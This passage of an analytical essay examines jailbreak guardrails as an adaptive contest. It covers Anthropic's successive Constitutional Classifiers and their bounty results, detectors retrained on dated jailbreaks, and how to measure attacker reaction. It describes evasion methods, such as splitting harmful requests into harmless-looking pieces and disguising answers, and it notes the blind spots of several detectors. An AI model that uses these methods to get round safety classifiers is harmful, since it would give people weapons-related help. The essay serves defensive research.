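During training, however, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame penalize the attacker for straying too far from its original way of writing, which limits how far it can go to exploit a weakness. In the marker example, this would correspond to a lower k. Real attackers face no such penalty. None of these tests let outside attackers and the defender keep adapting to each other, so they provide no direct evidence about convergence after deployment.

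A simulation is more informative when the defence fails. Real attackers can run the same search or train the same kind of model, so they can do at least as well as the simulated attacker unless the operator limits their access. The 39 jailbreaks that got past the Purple Agent in 200 rounds therefore show a real weakness. If a simulated attacker finds nothing, that rules out only the methods it could try.

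## Constitutional Classifiers: successive versions of a deployed guardrail

Operators simulate attackers and also pay people to attack their guardrails. The fullest public record of such paid attacks is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test results Anthropic has published for several versions since January 2025 suggest that attacks have come to take more effort, at least for people working by hand, but the results can't show whether the guardrail and its attackers are approaching a fixed point.

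### A guardrail trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content to allow and which to block. The chemical-weapons version, for instance, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks.

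Two classifiers learn from the results. One checks the user's prompt. The other estimates, after each word or part of a word Claude writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues also took harmless examples from contractors, not from users' conversations. The classifiers therefore learned from the traffic their developers expected, whereas repeated retraining uses traffic shaped by the previous version. Anthropic can cover a new threat by changing the constitution and generating new examples before any attacker supplies them.

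The company first had people attack a prototype. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to a bounty programme, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it over two months. Each could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single method that would get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype blocked about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

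For the next version, Sharma and colleagues described many more kinds of harmless content in the constitution, used smaller models as classifiers and reset the thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is few enough to be chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. These figures cover only chemical weapons, but with the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

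Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds to detect the largest share of jailbreaks while keeping false positives on several sets of benign requests below fixed limits. This avoids the weakness of Zhu and Han's single error limit, which counts false positives and false negatives together. The team had designed some of the jailbreaks to get past classifiers, but the jailbreaks didn't change when the thresholds did. Like the 2004 spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues, the guardrail was therefore designed for one round of adaptation by attackers, but not for their response to its final settings.

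### A week without changes

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the guardrail covering chemical weapons online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, which made it close to a single round of a Stackelberg game. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the project, reports that 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic accepted one of their methods as a universal jailbreak.

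The guardrail would have had a perfect record if the demonstration had ended after five days. The attackers' incentives also changed on the third day, when Anthropic first offered prizes: $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four successful attackers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after seven questions had been answered, the eighth took at least three more hours. An automated grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which made their task easier than that of someone who would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. But the classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they may have been easier to get past.

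### Four designs

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could split harmful content into pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the prompt would understand it. The first change was therefore to replace the two separate classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. It used about 50% more compute than they did.

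The next version reduced computation by working in two stages. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. A false alarm in the first stage usually only adds some computing time, because the larger classifier decides whether to refuse.

In the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a linear probe. This is a weighted sum of the numbers that the model's own layers produce as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to compute. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to an external classifier, and the final score is then

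0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and an external classifier overlap less than those of two external classifiers. An attack that fools one part of the production system is therefore less likely to fool the other.

For each version, bounty participants looked for a method that would get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found, the rate per thousand queries, a 95% interval for that rate, the share of production traffic refused, and the amount of computation relative to the first row.

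| Version | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval | Refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

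The first row describes a later implementation of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the earlier 0.38%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the production version would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### How much 21 vulnerabilities can show

The intervals come from a Poisson model, in which vulnerabilities are rare, independent events that occur at a constant rate. Because the production version's interval is based on a single vulnerability, it is so wide that it includes the rates found for all three earlier versions.

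Comparing the versions directly gives the same impression. The production version received 22% of the queries sent to it and the first version, but had only one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two. If they were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the production version would occur about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the exchange classifier against the first version gives 25%.

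The evidence is stronger for the change shared by the three later versions, which all judge prompt and answer together. Between them they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first version. If that change had made no difference, a split this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This figure is probably too low, because it comes from grouping the versions after seeing the results. The vulnerabilities also may not be independent, since someone who finds one working method can look for others like it.

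The bounty programme also changed between versions. For the last two, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and the grading criteria. These changes should have helped attackers or encouraged them to try harder. But Anthropic reduced the rewards for methods that answered only some of the questions, which may have led to fewer reports that only just qualify as high-risk.

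Queries are also a poor measure of effort. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and sent about 114 queries an hour. In the last two tests, sending queries no longer used up participants' credits. If this led them to send more queries per idea, the rate per query would fall even if the guardrail were no harder to get past.

The time needed to find a vulnerability doesn't rise steadily with each version. By the finders' estimates, the four methods that answered all eight questions for the first version took 27 hours on average, and the only such method for the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took 33 hours on average, and the one in the production version took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery took longer for the production version than for any other. But the quickest of 13 discoveries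 will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if both versions are equally hard to attack.

### Attackers outside the bounty

No bounty participant found a method that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The attacks found in the bounty were therefore weaker than the attackers' best response.

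The fortyfold rise in attack time from the previous year comes from tests by a different group, the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, that refuse requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute doesn't name the models, so their guardrails may not be successive versions of the same one, and two measurements can't establish a trend.

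The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and much less progress outside biology and for some developers' models. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them, which suggests that attack times won't rise simply because models improve.

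More recent figures show that a guardrail's measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had built an automated attacker and compared it with human participants in its bounty programmes. Across eight questions and three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons, the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

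Matching the best submission on a question doesn't necessarily mean getting a full answer, and Anthropic hasn't published the scores, which would show whether each generation was harder to attack than the one before. But the comparison shows that a guardrail's resistance to human attackers can overstate its resistance to automated ones. In the models, the attackers' cost function can decrease while the classifier stays the same, which changes both their best response and the distribution map.

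### A higher price for attackers

A Stackelberg leader can limit the damage from the attackers' best response by making attacks more expensive. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, based on its estimate that finding one would take a skilled attacker 50 hours at $520 an hour. The offer also changes the attackers' payoffs, because someone who finds a jailbreak can sell it to the defender instead of using it.

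Most attackers, however, wouldn't have to find a jailbreak themselves. If one person spends 50 hours on a method and shares it with 999 others, the average is three minutes each. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report therefore treats publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat. The company pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. A method that stops working after a week is less useful to everyone who copies it, even if it was no harder to find than before.

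Disguising an attack can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while applying two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, where guessing would give 25%. These results suggest that there is a limit on disguise, which decided whether retraining converged in the examples based on Zhu and Han's guardrail, but that it depends heavily on the method. Attackers would prefer the method that reduces accuracy less.

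Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to develop versions of the known attacks that preserve more of the model's ability. They gave this as a reason to change the design, even though the known attacks greatly reduced that ability. A Stackelberg leader likewise anticipates attackers' replies, although a full solution would also compare their replies to different designs. The automated attacker could make such comparisons much faster than a bounty programme.

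The rising effort needed for an attack doesn't favour the Stackelberg model over performative prediction, though. If changing a prompt takes more effort, traffic responds less to the classifier, so the sensitivity ε and the feedback ratio ρ both fall. In the marker example, suppose a redesign replaces a marker (k = 2) with one that attackers find harder to drop (k = 0.5). The leader's loss falls from −0.1 to −0.25, and the loss at the stable point falls from −0.056 to −0.222. Retraining also starts to converge. Both models predict that the redesign helps, and both treat it as a change to the problem, because each assumes a fixed set of classifiers to choose from.

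### No test of a fixed point

For the same reason, the four versions can't show whether retraining converges. The convergence theorem uses the distance between successive parameter vectors, which isn't defined when one version is a pair of separate classifiers and another is a probe combined with an external classifier. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, which changed the value of a successful attack.

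One could still compare versions by their predictions, as Mofakhami and colleagues do, and count how often two of them disagree about the same traffic, but Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the first three versions using a target of 0.1% refusals on a public collection of conversations. That choice largely explains why the refusal rates in the table appear to level off, at between 0.036% and 0.050% for the last three versions.

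Some of the traffic data may also have been collected before attackers could respond to the classifier being measured. Cunningham and colleagues describe the December 2025 measurement of the production version as a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a new classifier scores live requests while the old one still decides what to block. In that case, the 0.05% was measured before users could react to the new classifier.

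The bounty participants reacted to each version, but they weren't ordinary users, because they were working towards a payment for answering particular questions. To exclude people who weren't attacking, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, a hundred times the rate in production. The paper evaluates its probes on exchanges from participants whose work had never entered the training data, which implies that other participants' work had. Anthropic's classifiers are thus trained partly on attacks against earlier versions, but those attacks come from people whose incentives the company sets.

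Revisions can also change what counts as an error. When Anthropic rewrote the constitution of its biology classifier in August 2026, it changed the labels and therefore the loss. The stable point would therefore have moved even if users had kept sending the same requests.

A real test would keep the architecture, the guarded model and the constitution the same, retrain on several successive months of traffic, and check whether the versions differ on fewer and fewer requests. To do that, the operator would need to find the jailbreaks that got through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes one way to look for them, in which Claude briefly assesses after each response whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially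 harmful and 94% of those it labels high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, so real traffic now influences later versions.

The resulting sample would need careful sorting. If 100 in a million conversations were harmful, there would be 78 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Zhang and colleagues' system assigns each conversation a priority for human review, which should help. A harder problem is that the 78% detection rate is measured against the stronger classifier's judgement, so a jailbreak that neither system recognizes would count as benign in the new training data.

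## Ten months of recorded jailbreaks: drift without feedback

*JailbreaksOverTime*, which Julien Piet and colleagues released in April 2025, tests a jailbreak detector that is retrained over ten months of dated prompts. Weekly retraining worked very well. But the people who wrote the prompts never faced this detector, so the test shows how well a detector can follow attacks that change for other reasons, but not how strongly attackers react to a guardrail. To measure that, an operator would have to run different guardrails side by side.

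### Ten months rebuilt from votes

The collection holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, from which the team removed 54 jailbreaks.

About 900 of the jailbreaks are dated posts from sites such as Reddit and Discord, which Piet and colleagues relabelled. They simulated the other 3,000 using 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak prompts. In these copies they found 76 templates with a gap for a harmful request, and they drew ten at random for each day. Each draw imitated either a novice, who picks templates in proportion to their net votes, or an experienced user, who picks them in proportion to how fast they are gaining votes. A template could appear only on or after the day its net votes peaked. They filled each gap with a different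 harmful request.

The dates therefore reflect what was popular on a website, which may differ from what people sent to a model. With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, the average template appears about 40 times, so much of each week's traffic repeats earlier wording. The attacks are also old, and each is a single message written by hand.

### A detector that labels its own training data

The detector is a three-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify prompts. When the team trained it on the first month's data and never updated it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

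Retraining normally requires people to label new prompts, which is expensive. With self-labelling, the current detector labels the week's prompts, and the next detector trains on those labels as if they were correct, together with all the earlier data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

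A detector can learn from its own answers when jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose it recognizes any prompt within a distance of 1 from a jailbreak in its training data, and new jailbreaks move 0.3 further away each week. Without retraining, it starts missing them in the fourth week. With weekly retraining on its own labels, it recognizes each week's jailbreaks and adds them to its training data, which lets it recognize the next week's. But if a new attack appears at a distance of 2, the detector labels it benign and then trains on that mistake.

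The results fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks missed with different amounts of correctly labelled data at the start.

| Initial data | Retraining | False-positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
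| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With only a week of initial data, the first detector makes more mistakes and passes them on. Less frequent retraining makes this worse, because the attacks have changed more by the time the detector labels them. After a full month of initial data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining on the last month of traffic.

To save computing time, the team also tried retraining only on the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector then missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed without any retraining. These uncertain prompts are presumably also the ones it mislabels most often.

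### Attacks unlike the earlier ones

Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the collection. Among the attacks that had produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar pattern after leaving out one type of jailbreak at a time during training. The more a strategy differs from the others, the less likely the detector is to catch it.

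For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does. It first checks whether the model's answer was harmful. If so, another language model separates the jailbreak template from the request, and the monitor combines the template with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the template as a universal jailbreak.

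Among attacks that had produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind and 79% of the other. On the main collection it did worse than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also needs a harmful answer before it can start, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for people to review than to blocking them.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts that look unlike its training data and then updates the guardrail on them. When Ming and colleagues tested it at Sangfor on new kinds of harm, it never flagged two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary.

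### Newer dated records

Ming and colleagues' record of Sangfor's guardrail covers six new threats from April to June 2026, each of which had got past the version then in use. The table shows the F-measure on real traffic for each threat, in percent.

| Threat | First version | Just before its update | Just after its update | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
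| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Updates for earlier threats helped only a little with later ones, which suggests that the threats were too different for self-labelling. The first version caught 43% of harmful gambling requests, so it would have labelled most of them benign. It also blocked 67% of benign role-play prompts. Sangfor avoids this problem by having staff confirm each new threat before other language models write about 4,000 labelled examples. The system closed 14 of 15 threats this way, and staff took over the last, an attack in a language with little training data.

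The last column shows that the guardrail still recognizes the older threats, but not whether attackers have stopped using them, because the test sets don't change with each version.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, come closer to looking for a reaction by examining how WildChat conversations changed over time. In June 2023 the chatbot's answers became noticeably less toxic, which they attribute to an update of the underlying model, while the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same. They take this as evidence against an escalating arms race. But their measures, such as message length and variety of vocabulary, could miss users switching between templates of similar length. No group of users kept the old model, so other changes in June could also have hidden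 a reaction.

### Two explanations for the same history

*JailbreaksOverTime* explicitly assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. This is true by construction in the data, because each week's prompts are the same regardless of what the detector catches. The sensitivity ε to this detector is therefore zero in the test, and the results don't show what it would be after deployment.

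The prompts may well contain reactions to other defences. Piet and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks evolved partly because companies trained their models to resist known ones. But the collection doesn't record those defences, so the reactions can't be used to calculate a sensitivity either.

Successful retraining in this test is also no evidence that the detector reached a performatively stable point. Retraining would leave a detector at such a point unchanged, but this one needed regular updates because the best classifier kept changing. If traffic never reacted to the detector and nothing else changed, one round of retraining on enough data would suffice.

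Even a deployed guardrail's history can be misleading. Over six months, an operator might raise the weight on the marker from 0.5 to 0.7 while the share of jailbreaks carrying it falls from 75% to 65%. Attackers with k = 0.5 would produce exactly these numbers. But the sensitivity would be zero if attackers had dropped the marker anyway, perhaps because a new template became popular, and the operator then raised the weight for an unrelated reason.

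In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues call changes in the data caused by a model's predictions "performative drift" and all other changes "intrinsic drift". They point out that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish the two. Their method divides the data into bands, gives each band a label whether or not it is correct, and swaps the labels at regular intervals. If the data in a band become more or less common depending on the label, the predictions are probably the cause.

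The method worked in most of the simulations but failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. That is a concern for guardrails, since jailbreaks are also rare. The method also requires deliberately wrong decisions, which for a guardrail would mean letting through requests it has identified as harmful.

They also found that performative drift disappears once the model and its data have reached a stable state. So if traffic is steady, attackers may be insensitive to the guardrail, or they may have adapted to it long ago.

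### Two guardrails at the same time

To avoid making wrong decisions just for the test, an operator could compare two guardrails that are both good enough to deploy. The operator would randomly assign each account to one of them, give attackers time to adapt, and compare the prompts in the two groups. A new template on a forum or a change in the news would affect both groups, so any systematic difference between them would come from the guardrails.

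Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss recording a distribution map by deploying several classifiers, but they know of no work that has done this. They warn that it could be expensive or unethical, and that the results apply only to the classifiers tried and don't transfer to a different architecture.

Here is how the calculation would work with invented numbers. Group A gets a marker filter with a weight of 0.5 and group B one with a weight of 0.7. The operator gives harmful and benign requests equal influence in training. After two months, it labels 2,000 jailbreaks from each group and finds the marker in 75% of group A's and 65% of group B's. For this filter, the shift in traffic is the difference between those shares, so

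estimated ε = (0.75 − 0.65)/(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5.

For this filter ρ equals the sensitivity, so it is also 0.5. If the jailbreaks are independent, the 95% interval for ρ is about 0.36 to 0.64, well below 1. But if each group's jailbreaks come from 200 attackers who each send the same prompt ten times, each group has only 200 independent observations, and the interval widens to between 0.05 and 0.95.

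The two weights also have to be far enough apart. With weights of 0.50 and 0.52, the expected difference would be one percentage point, and even 2,000 independent jailbreaks per group would give an interval from about −0.9 to 1.9.

But an estimate below 1 doesn't establish the theorem's condition, because the limit has to hold for every pair of classifiers, as the definition in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) states. In the simulations of *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), traffic follows a normal distribution whose mean is ε times the parameters, so any pair gives the correct estimate. With the marker filter, the choice of pair matters. If attackers adapt with k = 2, all of them have dropped the marker at weights of both 0.5 and 0.7. An operator comparing those weights would measure no difference and conclude that ρ is zero, when it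 is actually 2 and full retraining would cycle. A third group with a weight of 0.2 would reveal the error, because 60% of its jailbreaks would still carry the marker.

An estimate reliably above 1 shows only that the guarantee doesn't apply. But the experiment also shows the direction of the reaction, which indicates whether smaller updates should help.

### The nearest existing experiment

The security company Lakera has run a randomized trial with real attackers, though for a different purpose. In its online game Gandalf, players try to make a language model reveal a password. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players in October and November 2024. The game randomly assigned each player one of three language models and one of three tasks, and it randomized the order of three defences: a filter for forbidden words, a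 second language model that checks the conversation, and a longer set of instructions.

The prompts are public, so one could compare players who met the word filter first with players who met the second language model first. Both groups had already passed the same earlier levels, so the comparison would be fair and would show how attacks differ between defences. Pfister and colleagues classified the attacks by technique and found that some techniques never appeared against some defences, although small numbers could partly explain this.

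The trial can't provide a value for ε, because there is no parameter distance between a word filter and a set of instructions. Players also learn from the game roughly which defence they face, and each level ends when a player wins or gives up, whereas a guardrail's traffic depends on what attackers learn and share over weeks. Players could also leave the trial for the ordinary game, and even when the trial was the default for everyone, it received only about 30% of prompts. If frustrated players left some defences more often than others, the remaining players would no longer be comparable across defences.

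### Attackers in both groups

In a real deployment, attackers could open several accounts or share prompts with people in the other group, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the reaction. In the marker example, suppose that half the attackers in each group use shared prompts adapted to the average weight of 0.6. The shares with the marker become 72.5% and 67.5%, and the estimate of ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. At weights where some attackers still use the marker, a true ρ of 1.5 would be estimated as 0.75, and the operator would wrongly expect the guarantee to hold.

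Assigning whole organizations or language communities to one guardrail would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent units to compare. Attackers could also notice that one guardrail is easier to get past and move their accounts to that group. The operator should therefore analyse accounts by their original assignment and keep new accounts separate. It could instead switch everyone between the two guardrails every few weeks, but attackers would remember what they learned from the previous one.

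An operator who ends the experiment before attackers have adapted will underestimate the sensitivity. The operator also shouldn't check the results every day and stop as soon as a difference looks significant. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) notes that ordinary statistical tests can lose their validity when used this way. The operator can set an end date in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

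### Prompts missing from the logs

An operator that keeps only blocked prompts would estimate ρ incorrectly even if the groups were perfectly separate. Suppose both guardrails block 90% of jailbreaks with the marker and 30% of those without it. Among blocked jailbreaks, 90% then carry the marker in group A and 85% in group B. The operator would estimate ρ at 0.26, about half the true value, because the guardrails mostly block prompts that still have the marker.

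The operator needs a random sample of all prompts, including those that got through. The same people or the same independent classifier should label both groups. If each guardrail labelled its own traffic, differences in their mistakes would look like differences in attackers' behaviour. Blocked attackers may also try again, so the stricter guardrail could receive more prompts from the same number of people. Giving every account equal weight would correct for this.

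False positives need checking on live traffic as well. *Beyond AUROC* warns that a threshold set to block a given share of benign prompts in one test set may block a different share of real users' benign prompts. Two guardrails that seem equally strict in the laboratory may therefore differ in strictness after deployment.

### Choosing a distance

The marker example has one feature, so the shift in traffic is easy to measure. For real prompts, the operator could compare the distributions of a classifier's scores or of the prompts' embeddings. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for scores, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This statistic is simple, but it misses any change in wording that leaves the distribution of scores the same. In mixed production traffic, it also raised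 5.4 times as many false alarms until the thresholds were recalibrated on representative data.

For embeddings, Leong uses maximum mean discrepancy, which can detect such changes in wording. Another common method trains a classifier to tell the two groups of prompts apart, in order to estimate how much more common each prompt has become. It failed to do this for three of the four safety classifiers tested because it separated the groups perfectly. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped.

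These statistics can show that traffic has shifted, but dividing them by the parameter change doesn't give the ε in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, because that ε is defined with earth mover's distance. The smoothness of the loss must be measured using the same distance. If an operator multiplies all embeddings by ten, the measured shift becomes ten times as large and the smoothness ten times as small, so ρ is unchanged only if both use the new scale.

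Earth mover's distance is hard to estimate in many dimensions, because even two samples from the same traffic can appear far apart. The operator should therefore run the same guardrail on two separate groups and measure the distance between them. If that distance is 0.29 and the distance between groups with different guardrails is 0.31, most of the apparent shift is sampling noise.

A more direct test is to refit the guardrail to each group's traffic and check whether the refitted versions are closer together than the deployed ones. In the marker example, refitting gives weights of 0.75 for group A and 0.65 for group B. The distance between the weights falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which gives the same ratio of 0.5 without separate estimates of sensitivity, smoothness or convexity.

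For neural guardrails, the operator could measure how often the two deployed versions disagree on a fixed set of prompts, then do the same for the two refitted versions. If disagreement falls from 4% to 2%, retraining has brought this pair closer, though other pairs could behave differently. Some disagreement comes from randomness in training, so the operator should also train twice on the same data to measure how much.
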